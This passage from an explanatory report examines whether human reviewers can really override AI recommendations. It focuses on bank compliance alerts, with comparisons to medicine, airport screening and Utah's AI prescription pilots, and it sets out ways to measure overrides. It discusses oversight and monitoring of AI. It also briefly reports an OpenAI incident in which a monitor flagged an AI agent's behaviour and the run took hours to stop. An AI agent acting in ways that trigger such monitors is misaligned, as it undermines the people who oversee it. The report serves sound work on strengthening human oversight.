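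In the earlier example of an AI that errs in 2% of cases, the analyst disagreed with it on 116 of every 1,000 alerts, or about seven in 60. To meet the target, this analyst would have to drop about three doubts a day, probably the ones that take longest to investigate, which aren't necessarily the weakest.

The labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this explanation, since people corrected fewer errors when a correction took more effort. That speed targets have the same effect on compliance analysts is an inference, but it is plausible enough that a bank should test it before setting a target.

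### When nobody has said who may disagree

An organisation new to AI may tell analysts that they "remain responsible" for every decision without explaining what they are allowed to do when they disagree with a recommendation. The first analyst with doubts asks a supervisor, who doesn't know whether the model team has to agree to an override. The alert misses its internal deadline while they wait for an answer, and the next time the analyst has doubts, they accept the recommendation.

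In the survey by Compliance Week and konaAI, 29% of respondents reported missing or inconsistent policies on AI. Evidence from Poland's employment offices suggests that local managers can undermine even a clear written right to override. Nobody has measured how often this happens in compliance, but it may be worse where executives drive adoption, because an analyst who overrides the tool many times in its first month is also producing evidence against a purchase that someone senior has just defended.

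*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that organisations can keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to scrutinise what an AI recommends, when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but it explains why such failures last. The organisation chart still includes a reviewer, so nobody notices that anything is missing.

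### Nothing to compare with

Few organisations know how many mistakes their staff made before they introduced AI. Suppose a bank introduces an AI in January and discovers in June that 3% of closures in a sample were wrong. If analysts working alone used to get 5% wrong, the AI has helped, but if they used to get 1% wrong, the error rate has tripled. Without the earlier figure, the tool's supporters and critics can both claim that June's result proves them right.

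The same gap makes override rates hard to interpret, since a low rate can mean either that the AI is accurate or that reviewers defer to it. Managers are therefore likely to judge the system by what is easy to count, such as hours saved and backlog size, and these figures improve when reviewers stop checking.

There is reasonable evidence that organisations lack good measures, but less evidence that this makes overrides fail. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms and 76% of large financial institutions found it difficult to measure the value of AI. Ethisphere, a company that benchmarks corporate ethics programmes, surveyed 134 organisations in the summer of 2026. It advises compliance teams to start measuring their own use of AI now, on the grounds that they can't reconstruct a baseline later. This is slightly too strong, because a bank can still reopen a random sample of alerts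 that people closed before the AI arrived and have someone judge them again. But it can't recover how long those reviews took or what the analyst looked at unless it recorded this at the time.

### Training that leaves out the errors

Training for a new tool tends to show it working. A trainer opens a well-chosen alert, the AI summarises it correctly, and the analysts learn how to accept or reject its recommendation. They don't see a wrong recommendation, so when the house painter's alert arrives, they don't know that this AI matches amounts reliably but often fails to compare names.

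In the Compliance Week and konaAI survey, 47% of respondents reported problems with training and 54% reported a lack of AI expertise. Training is a common worry, but these answers don't show what the training left out or how many errors resulted.

Better training may also achieve less than hoped. Flawed advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan after their 20 hours of training. General lessons on AI's weaknesses may be too general to help with the case on the screen. Practice on the particular tool's known errors may plausibly work better, but that trial didn't test it.

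### A good first month

New adopters often watch a system closely at first and relax when it performs well. Kasneci and Kasneci call the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much the evidence justifies. Each satisfactory answer makes the next check seem less necessary, and serious failures may be too rare to correct that impression.

A month in which an analyst notices no errors can be weak evidence that the AI is reliable. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends closing one alert in 500, and each analyst reviews 800 such recommendations a month and notices half of the errors. On average, an analyst receives 1.6 wrong recommendations a month and notices 0.8, and the chance of noticing none is about 45%. In a team of ten, four or five people would therefore notice no errors that month, although the AI had given the team about 16 wrong recommendations.

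Those analysts may then check less carefully and notice a smaller share of the errors in the second month, which makes the AI look even better. The calculation doesn't prove that analysts become less careful, but the heart-sound experiment shows that people can miss even a drastic decline in an AI's accuracy.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Analysts learn to judge alerts partly by doing the slow work that AI takes over. Someone who has assembled hundreds of account histories knows what a house painter's income usually looks like and which payments don't fit. If the AI writes the summary, experienced analysts practise less and new ones may never learn. The bank may not notice until the experienced people leave and the remaining reviewers can follow the AI's reasoning but can't reach a different conclusion on their own.

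The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to AI, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. It also tested a visual skill that doctors use under time pressure, which is different from reading a bank file. Still, a decline within three months would mean that skill can fade during an organisation's pilot.

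In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions named loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a risk, compared with 42% of regulators. The survey measured only concern, and the institutions may be more worried because they know how much of their expertise belongs to a few senior employees.

Loss of skill matters more for overrides than for ordinary use of the tool. An analyst who has forgotten how to build an account history can still work quickly as long as the AI is right. The loss shows only when the AI is wrong, which is when the bank needs the analyst's judgment.

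### Updates that nobody announces

Reviewers gradually learn where a system goes wrong. An analyst may discover over three months that the AI misreads the names of foreign companies, and start checking every name. If the vendor updates the model, the new version may read names correctly but overlook old transactions. The analyst keeps checking the names, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the tool has improved.

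Many organisations are exposed to this problem. The Cambridge survey found that 63% of financial firms used internal workflows built on other companies' foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks). The model behind a bank's software can therefore change even when the bank hasn't changed the software itself.

Even detailed usage logs may not show that a model has changed. The software company gave He and colleagues its logs, but they did not include which model each developer was using, so the researchers couldn't tell when anyone had switched. It is unknown whether unannounced updates have caused compliance teams to miss cases. A team without version records would struggle to find out, because it would see only that its analysts had started making different mistakes.

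### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

Staff can also stop using a tool altogether. *Triple Cardiovascular Disease Detection With an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (2026) describes a trial in British general practice of a stethoscope that uses AI to detect heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned whole practices to continue as usual or to receive the device with training and help introducing it.

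The trial involved 205 practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients, according to Gulf News' *AI stethoscope shows promise in detecting heart disease earlier*. Doctors used the device in nearly 13,000 examinations over 12 months. If about half the practices had it, each used it two or three times a week on average.

*Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, in Medicine Today, reports that after a year, practices with the stethoscope had not detected significantly more of any of the three conditions. By then, 70% of the practices that received it had stopped using it or used it infrequently. Mihir Kelshiker, one of the lead researchers, told Digital Health (*AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*) that the device added steps to routine care and was not well integrated with patient records.

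Patients whom doctors examined with the AI stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure within a year, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. This is weaker evidence than the main result because doctors used the device at their own discretion, according to the trial's design paper, and may have chosen patients who already seemed likely to have a heart problem.

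False alarms may also have discouraged the doctors. Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it. That rate can be acceptable in a first test, but most of the alerts a busy doctor sees are then false. Kelshiker's explanation concerns the extra work, so the effect of false alarms is a guess.

The trial provides strong evidence that training and a capable tool don't guarantee continued use. It is weaker evidence about overrides, because doctors who don't use the device never see a recommendation they could reject. Compliance analysts often can't avoid the AI's output, since it appears on every alert. If checking the tool's sources is optional, an analyst short of time may stop doing that instead. The same practical pressures would explain this, but the trial did not examine it.

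### Going around the rules

Other staff use AI too much. In the survey by Compliance Week and konaAI, 42% of respondents reported that employees used AI in ways the organisation didn't know about or manage. An analyst might paste a customer's file into a public chatbot, ask whether the payment looks suspicious and write up the answer as their own view. Because the bank's records then show a human judgment, its review controls don't apply, and only the analyst, who used the chatbot to save time, could override its answer.

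Management can also bypass the rules. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded that controls were not keeping up with the deployment of autonomous AI. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of AI decision-makers in the survey knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster.

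*EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. Almost all of the companies (98%) had a formal AI policy, but about half of those piloting or deploying agents had not updated their governance to cover the agents.

The 47% is the share of companies where this had happened at some point, not the share of AI systems that skipped governance. The survey covered whole companies rather than compliance departments, and EY sells advice on the problem it describes. Still, the survey is useful evidence that having a policy is a poor sign that a company follows it, especially as people have little reason to exaggerate their own company's lapses.

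Bypassing governance can cause several of the other failures at once. If a bank skips its approval process to meet a launch date, probably nobody asks beforehand who may override the system, how long a review takes and how many errors staff made without the AI. The answers are harder to get after the launch, because analysts are already working with the AI.

More encouragingly, Neely's commentary reports that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. Some organisations evidently find weaknesses before their staff encounter them while handling alerts.

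### Do skipped checks lead to fines?

In a survey by Enhesa, a company that sells information on regulation, 37% of teams that skip verification of AI output entirely had received a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of teams that don't (EHS Today, *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines*, 2026). Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, repeated in November that teams without checks were nearly three times as likely to report a fine.

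Enhesa surveyed 273 senior decision-makers in compliance, risk, legal affairs, sustainability, and environment, health and safety at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. Forty per cent said their teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Such guidance covers what the rules require, so the survey is only indirect evidence about the review of individual alerts.

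The headline in EHS Today presents the fines as a result of skipping review, which the survey can't establish. Overloaded teams, for instance, may both skip checks and break more rules. Suppose 40% of overloaded teams get fined and 10% of the others, and that checking AI output makes no difference in either group. If nine in ten of the teams that skip checks are overloaded, and one in ten of those that check, the fines come out as follows:

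- Teams that skip checks: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 10% = 37%
- Teams that check: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10% = 13%

These figures match the survey's exactly, although they assume that checking has no effect on fines. The assumptions are extreme, but milder ones could still explain part of the difference.

Some of the fines may also be for conduct from before the team used AI, because regulators can take years to investigate. Respondents willing to admit that they skip checks may be more willing to admit to a fine, which could explain the link.

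Even so, checking probably makes some difference, since 56% of respondents said they had already faced a negative outcome from unverified or incorrect AI output. To measure how much, researchers would need to know when each team began or stopped checking, and count only fines for decisions that involved AI.

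## How can an organisation tell whether its overrides work?

To find out whether its overrides work, an organisation has to test its reviewers on known errors and re-examine some of the outputs they accepted. Tracking the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers override, takes less effort because case software can usually calculate it automatically. But the override rate combines right and wrong overrides and leaves out errors that nobody noticed. In the illustrative figures below, two teams each receive 10,000 recommended closures in a month, 200 of them wrong.

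| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 414 | 414 |
| Override rate | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Overrides that were right | 120 | 20 |
| False overrides | 294 | 394 |
| Missed cases | 80 | 180 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 10% |
| Error rate among accepted closures | 0.8% | 1.9% |

If Team B had picked 414 closures at random, it would have caught about eight errors. If a missed case counts as ten times as bad as a needless escalation, Team A's overrides nearly halve the harm from the AI's errors, while Team B's increase it by about 10%.

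### What an unusual override rate can mean

A very low override rate can mean that the AI is good, that reviewers defer to it, or that overriding takes too much work. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. According to the European Union paper on human oversight, this high rate of agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about whether officers judged for themselves.

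*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing. That conclusion is fair only over many cases. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time, an analyst who handles 60 alerts in a day has a 30% chance of receiving no wrong recommendations. Over 500 alerts that chance is close to zero, so an analyst with no overrides has almost certainly let errors through.

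A very high override rate can mean that the AI is poor, that analysts distrust it, or that analysts and the AI's designers disagree about which cases should be escalated. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight and recommends reading individual cases as well.

When the override rate changes suddenly, the cause may be a model update, a new speed target or a different mix of alerts. Suppose analysts override 2% of recommendations on domestic payments and 10% on foreign ones. If foreign payments grow from a fifth of the queue to half, the overall rate rises from 3.6% to 6%, even though neither the AI nor the analysts have changed. A manager should break the rate down by type of alert, model version and date before drawing conclusions. The override rate can prompt a closer look, but managers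 need other measures to judge the overrides.

### Testing reviewers on known errors

An organisation can check whether reviewers catch errors by placing seeded test cases, which have a known wrong AI output, in the normal queue. For example, a bank's quality team could take an old alert that the AI got wrong, change the names, dates and amounts, and attach the original recommendation. The share of seeded cases that reviewers correct in time is an estimate of the catch rate.

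What the test measures depends on where the test case enters the process. If the quality team puts it directly on an analyst's screen, the test measures only whether the analyst detects the error and acts on it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes seeding flaws across everything AI agents do and counting those that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. At a bank whose analysts see only a sample of closures, such a test would also count the errors that never reach them.

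The number of cases needed depends on how precise the answer has to be:

number of cases = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / m²

Here c is the expected catch rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a catch rate near 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the bank needs about 93 seeded cases. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 369.

Ninety-three cases are enough to estimate a team's catch rate but too few to estimate each analyst's. In a team of ten, each analyst would get about nine cases, and the 95% confidence interval for someone who caught five of nine would run from about 21% to 86%.

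#### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have long used seeded tests. In threat-image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was a fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image.

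Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through. Screeners who found more of the fake images also found more of the real items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

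The scores on the projected fakes still overstated how well screeners detected threats, since screeners found a larger share of the fakes than the 79% of items they found in covert tests. Buser and colleagues conclude that a screener who finds 90% of the fakes should not be expected to find 90% of real threats, though the scores can help compare screeners or track changes over time.

They also calculated how many tests it takes to tell screeners apart. About 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. That is adequate for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests per person. A bank could rarely seed that many test cases, so it should use the results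 to find weak points in the process, not to rank analysts.

#### When reviewers recognise the tests

Screeners' scores on the fake images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images. The researchers advise replacing more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%. An analyst could also learn to recognise a bank's tests, for instance because the invented customers have unusually tidy files.

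A forensic laboratory in Houston has shown that careful preparation can keep tests hidden. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2019) that the laboratory's quality division submitted 973 invented cases between 2015 and 2018 and that analysts recognised only 51. The division, which is separate from the sections it tests, copied the packaging, wording and case numbers of ordinary police submissions, and the case software hid the tests from everyone outside the division.

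Even well-hidden tests can mislead if they contain the wrong errors. A quality team can only seed mistakes it has thought of, and analysts may have thought of the same ones. Real errors discovered later make better test cases. The team also needs to break results down by type of error and severity. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces harm, and analysts could catch most of the minor mistakes while missing the serious ones.

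Seeding can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. People find rare targets less often than common ones, and adding 93 seeded cases to a month of 10,000 closures would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 2.9%. Analysts who know that tests are in the queue may also pay more attention. The extra attention helps the bank as long as the tests continue, but it makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be without them.

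Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work at the leading AI companies, although the companies test their automated monitors. Airports and forensic laboratories are therefore the best available guide, even though they don't do compliance work.

#### Keeping tests away from real cases

Tests should use only invented cases or altered copies of old ones. Attaching a wrong recommendation to a live alert would be the most dangerous way to run a test, because if the analyst missed the error, the bank would delay a real report. At 20 minutes each, 93 tests take 31 hours of analysts' time, so a team with a backlog should spread them over several months.

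An invented customer must also never end up in a report to the authorities. The Houston laboratory faced a similar risk, because its tests could have put false entries into police databases. Hundl and colleagues describe how staff supplied their own fingerprints under aliases, and these prints went only into a local database. The laboratory used an internal list of test DNA profiles to keep them out of the national database.

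A bank's quality team could withdraw each test as soon as the analyst has decided, before an investigator starts work or the software changes any customer's risk score. The bank should also keep the test case out of the archive that the AI searches for precedents, and record it in a separate register so that auditors can see what happened.

Analysts won't always answer a test with a yes or no. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report that the Houston laboratory's firearms examiners made no false match and no false exclusion in 51 invented cases. But they called 40% of the comparisons inconclusive, which the laboratory accepts when the evidence is poor. A bank's analyst might similarly respond to a seeded case by requesting a document. If the request keeps the case from being closed, it seems reasonable to count it as a catch, provided the bank sets this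 rule before the test and reports such answers separately.

### Re-examining accepted closures

Seeded cases show how reviewers handle errors the bank invented or copied. To find out how many real errors get through, the bank has to have someone recheck a random sample of accepted closures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends auditing a sample of cases where people agreed with the machine.

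The second person must not see the AI's answer or the first analyst's decision, because either could influence the new judgment. Houston's firearms section uses what it calls blind verification, in which the second examiner works without the first one's notes and conclusions. In a bank, the second person would receive the original documents without the AI's summary, which could omit the same fact again.

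A sample without errors is less reassuring than it looks. If the true error rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 closures would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. Finding none in 300 therefore puts the upper limit at about 1%, with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, a good approximation is:

upper limit when the sample contains no errors ≈ 3 / number of cases

With 100 closures the limit is about 3%. Even 1% of Team A's 9,586 accepted closures would be 96 missed cases.

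Team A actually has 80 missed cases among those closures, or 0.8%. A sample of 300 would contain two or three on average, but about 8% of the time it would contain none. To estimate an error rate that low to within 0.4 percentage points, the bank would have to re-examine around 2,000 closures. Re-examining even 300 would take 150 hours at half an hour each, about a month's work for one analyst. Most banks will need to combine results over several months and accept a rough answer.

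The sample also provides a check on the seeded tests, because it allows the bank to estimate the catch rate for real errors:

catch rate = overrides that were right / (overrides that were right + estimated missed cases)

Team A's catch rate is 120 / (120 + 80), or 60%. But a sample of 300 could easily contain one missed case or five. One would suggest 32 missed cases among all accepted closures and a catch rate of 79%, while five would suggest 160 missed cases and a catch rate of 43%. If the seeded tests gave a catch rate of 90% and several months of sampling gave 45%, the tests would probably be too easy.

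#### When the re-examiner is wrong

Re-examiners make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, their false objections can outnumber the real errors they find. Suppose a re-examiner finds 80% of the real errors but also wrongly objects to 2% of the correct closures. In a sample of 300 from Team A, the re-examiner would flag about two real errors and six correct closures. The bank would report an error rate of 2.7%, more than three times the true rate.

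A third person should therefore decide every disagreement without knowing which view was the original decision. This removes many of the false objections, but not the errors that both the analyst and the re-examiner missed. The bank can estimate how many errors they both missed by putting some known errors into the re-examiner's sample as well.

Some cases have no answer that everyone will accept. In Houston, even the section manager couldn't establish the correct answer for 12 comparisons of bullets that the laboratory had fired itself, because the identifying marks were missing or had rubbed off. Deciding whether a payment is suspicious involves more judgment than matching a bullet to a gun. Reporting some closures as disputed is more honest than forcing each one into "right" or "wrong".

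Organisations should also record errors found outside the random sample. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a defect in AI-generated work was found during review, after review or once the work was in use, and how long it took to find. A bank could do the same when a subpoena reveals that an old closure was a mistake. Such discoveries can reveal new kinds of error, but they are too rare to replace the random sample.

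### Checking how overrides turn out

The share of overrides later upheld takes less work to measure, since an investigator already looks at the alerts that analysts escalate against the AI's advice. The bank has to define "upheld" first. If it counts only cases that end in a report to the authorities, it will mark down analysts who were right to escalate an alert that turned out to have an innocent explanation. It would be better to count an override as upheld when the investigator, judging from what the analyst could see at the time, agrees that the alert needed more work. The bank should exclude cases still under investigation.

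A higher share of correct overrides isn't always better. Team A's share is low at 29%, but it is well above the break-even point, which is about 9% if a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrong override. Team B's 5% is below it. An analyst who made only 20 overrides in the month, all correct, would score 100% while missing 180 errors. If managers rewarded a high share, analysts would learn to override only when they were certain.

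When an analyst closes an alert that the AI flagged for escalation, no investigator follows up, so the bank has to send a sample of these overrides for blind re-examination.

### Measuring how quickly an override takes effect

To measure the delay, the bank has to record when the AI produced its output, when a person began to review it, when that person overrode it, and when the override took effect in every connected system. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run, which a report on how quickly staff respond to alerts would have left out.

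The most common mistake in timing overrides is to stop timing when the case file changes, even though a payment may still be going through. Averages can also hide long delays. If 95 overrides take effect in one minute and five take two days, the median is one minute, so the bank should also report the slowest cases and how many overrides came too late to prevent the action.

Seeded cases don't test the steps after the analyst's decision if the quality team withdraws them at that point. The bank can test those steps in a copy of its systems by overriding an invented payment and checking whether it stops. For agents that act on their own, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular drills that measure how long it takes to halt them. Some drills should take place on busy days, because a surge of flagged cases can slow every later step.

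### Why review time is only a warning sign

Very short reviews are a warning sign. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers using AI-assisted targeting systems in an armed conflict spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing a target before approving it, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. If the house painter's contract takes two minutes to read and analysts typically close such alerts in 40 seconds, they can't be reading the contract.

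Review time alone doesn't show whether a decision was careful. An experienced analyst may recognise a duplicate alert in ten seconds, and a 30-minute review may include a phone call about something else. Kasneci and Kasneci list review time and the detection of seeded errors among possible indicators of whether oversight is real, but describe these indicators as illustrative and not universally validated.

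The bank will learn more from checking unusually fast closures than from setting a minimum review time, which analysts could easily meet by leaving the file open. It should check the log to see whether the analyst opened the decisive document, and send some of these closures for blind re-examination. It should keep the results separate from those of the random sample, because closures chosen for their speed may contain more errors than the rest.

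## How can an organisation bring in AI without losing its ability to override it?

An organisation can keep its ability to override AI by introducing the system in stages and reducing human review only where it has evidence that the system needs less of it. It first measures how people perform without AI. It then does shadow running, in which the AI processes real cases while people decide without seeing its output. Next, it shows people the AI's recommendations but still has them review every case, and it reduces review for some types of case only after that. No study appears to have compared compliance teams that did this with teams that introduced everything at once, so the main reason for using stages is what each one can reveal.

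| Stage | The bank moves on when | The bank stops or goes back when |
|---|---|---|
| People work without AI | It knows their error rate and review time for each type of alert | Analysts can't agree on what counts as an error |
| Shadow running | The AI makes no more serious errors than people do | The vendor changes the model, which restarts the stage |
| AI recommends, people review every case | Reviewers catch most seeded errors, even in busy weeks, and the team misses fewer cases than before | The team misses more cases than it did without AI |
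| Lighter review for some types of alert | It stays here as long as random samples remain within a set limit | A serious error, a model update or a change in customers returns that type to full review |

The bank should write down the actual limits before each stage begins, because a team that has already promised savings will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

### Measuring people first

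To get a baseline, a bank re-examines a random sample of old closures and times ordinary reviews for a few weeks. It should also give some files to two analysts who can't see each other's decisions. If they agree on 92% of the files, an AI that agrees with analysts 92% of the time matches them as well as a colleague would, so requiring 99% would make little sense.

Utah has made this comparison for medicine. Since January 2026, the state has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The state's slides for its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The company claims 97% agreement with doctors, according to a physician's essay, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That figure means little unless we know how often doctors agree with each other. Even equal agreement doesn't guarantee equal safety,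 since the AI's rare mistakes could be worse than the clinicians'.

If two analysts disagree on a third of the files, the bank has to agree on a standard for judging them before it can call any AI output wrong.

### Shadow running

Shadow running shows how the AI performs on the bank's own alerts. Suppose that over two months the AI and the analysts separately judge 2,000 alerts and disagree on 160. Senior staff settle these without knowing which decision was whose, and find the AI wrong in 40 and the analysts wrong in 120. They also check 200 of the 1,840 alerts on which both agreed and find one shared mistake, which suggests about nine across the 1,840. In total, the AI was wrong on about 49 alerts (2.5%) and the analysts on about 129 (6.5%).

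That is a good average result for the AI, but it may still do badly on some kinds of alert. If 30 of its 40 errors in the disputed alerts concern payments from foreign companies, the bank should fix that problem or not use the AI on those payments. The bank also has to reopen any alerts its analysts wrongly closed, so shadow running already catches some missed cases.

Shadow running uncovers errors that are useful later for training and for seeded test cases, but it can't show how analysts will behave once they see the AI's answer. The analysts got those 40 alerts right on their own, and some would probably have changed their minds after reading a confident recommendation.

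### Reviewing every recommendation

When the AI's recommendations appear on the screen, the bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate, how often they make false overrides and how long a careful review takes. It should keep measuring long enough to include a busy period, because analysts who open every document in a quiet week may stop doing so when the queue doubles.

A low catch rate may have causes other than a bad AI, such as a screen that hides the evidence or an override that takes too long. The bank can fix these without leaving this stage. But if the team misses more cases than it did without AI, analysts should go back to deciding unaided while the AI runs in the background.

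### Lighter review, one type of alert at a time

Once people read only a sample, the AI's error rate matters much more than the reviewers' catch rate, since most errors never reach a reviewer. Suppose a simple type of alert occurs 10,000 times a month, and the AI wrongly recommends closing 20. If reviewers check every case and catch 60% of the errors, eight cases are missed. If they check a random 10%, about 19 are missed. Lighter review therefore adds 11 missed cases a month and saves 9,000 reviews. This may be worthwhile if analysts working alone used to miss 50, and if the time saved lets them find more than 11 missed cases elsewhere.

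Doctronic's pilot also loosens review separately for each group of medicines, so success with blood-pressure drugs doesn't lead to lighter review for asthma drugs. According to Nonalgorithmic, the design has the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by a law firm, instead describes a random sample of about 10% after the first 250. The state has also tightened the pilot in places, and one drug came off the list, according to the state's slides.

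This works only if the system sorts cases correctly. Some of the medicines on Doctronic's list need blood tests for safe use, but researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in public materials to show that the AI can access laboratory results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Similarly, a bank's software might file the house painter's alert under "property sale, contract on file" and send it to lighter review because it doesn't compare the buyer with the payer.

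### What can 100 patients show?

In October 2026, Utah started a one-year pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a physician approves each prescription in the first stage, which is limited to 100 patients. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards each day. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

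A hundred patients are enough to find frequent errors and practical faults, such as prescriptions that never reach the pharmacy, but too few to learn much about rare errors, especially if the physician overlooks some. The table assumes one prescription per patient.

| How often the AI makes a serious error | Chance that the first 100 cases contain at least one | Chance that a physician who notices half of them notices at least one |
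|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 5% |

If the AI makes a serious error once in 100 cases, the physician would probably finish the first stage without noticing one, but the AI would make about 100 such errors among 10,000 patients.

Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. At that rate, the first 100 cases would produce about four disagreements. The reasons for those disagreements would be more informative than the percentage, since a physician might merely prefer a different cream or might have spotted a dangerous misdiagnosis. The first patients may also be unusual because they sought out a new app, and some side effects may appear only after the stage has ended.

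The number of patients measures how much review has taken place but not how well it went, so a bank that copies these stages should add the results it needs to see before moving on. The pilot's contract is also worth copying. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the licensing division and the company also signed, any change to the safety protocol requires a written amendment signed by all parties, so the company can't relax its own checks without the others' agreement. A bank could require someone whose budget doesn't depend on the savings to sign such changes.

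*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that human review becomes episodic rather than continuous in pilots of this kind. The objection is fair, since a weekly sample does nothing for patients outside it. Acne patients, though, can see whether a treatment is failing and can complain. Nobody notices and complains in this way when a money-laundering alert is wrongly closed, so a bank should loosen review more slowly than Utah.

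### Who can stop the system?

The bank should name a person who can stop the AI, for one type of alert or altogether, without asking whoever bought it. Otherwise, people who see a danger may have no power to act on it. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt to the Doctronic AI prescription pilot and the state refused. State officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. The state may well have been right, since a practitioner still had to authorise every request at that point. But the board, which had expertise and serious worries, could only write a letter asking the state to stop the pilot.

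The power to stop an AI tool is also of little use if too few people can do the work by hand. In the earlier example, a bank cut its analysts from ten to four. Without AI, those four could review only 56 of the 140 alerts that arrive each day, so a manager who found a fault would hesitate to switch the tool off. Staffing cuts should therefore wait until the results have held through a busy period with every case reviewed, and even then the bank needs a plan for finding extra reviewers quickly.

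Until that stage the bank doesn't know how much time a careful review takes. If it takes 20 minutes, the bank should plan for 20, with more for overrides, and drop any target for alerts cleared per hour. Otherwise human reviews could thin out, as they did at the software company when its output doubled. Nobody seems to have tested whether removing a speed target raises the catch rate, but a bank could find out by removing it for half of a team and comparing the two halves' results on seeded cases.

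### Training, feedback and practice

Showing people an AI's mistakes during training seems to make them check its output more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people operated a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen some of its failures in training verified its advice more thoroughly than those who hadn't, though the training didn't eliminate insufficient checking. The study is small and old, but this kind of training is closer to a reviewer's task than a general course on AI's weaknesses. A bank can train analysts on a mix of errors and correct outputs from shadow running, so that they learn to tell them apart and don't simply reject more.

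People who override an AI also need to hear what effect it had. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors for three months, during which the tutors received comments on some of their feedback to the AI. One tutor valued these comments but wanted them sooner and more often. One tutor called correcting the AI's misbehaviour "empowering". The AI changed once in response to their feedback, and tutors then expected that a bigger effect on its behaviour would make the repetitive work more tolerable.

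The lecturer in that study wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before letting it change what students saw. A bank should likewise confirm that overrides were right before using them to adjust the AI, because wrong overrides will teach the system to make new mistakes. The bank can still tell an analyst within days what an investigator concluded about an escalation.

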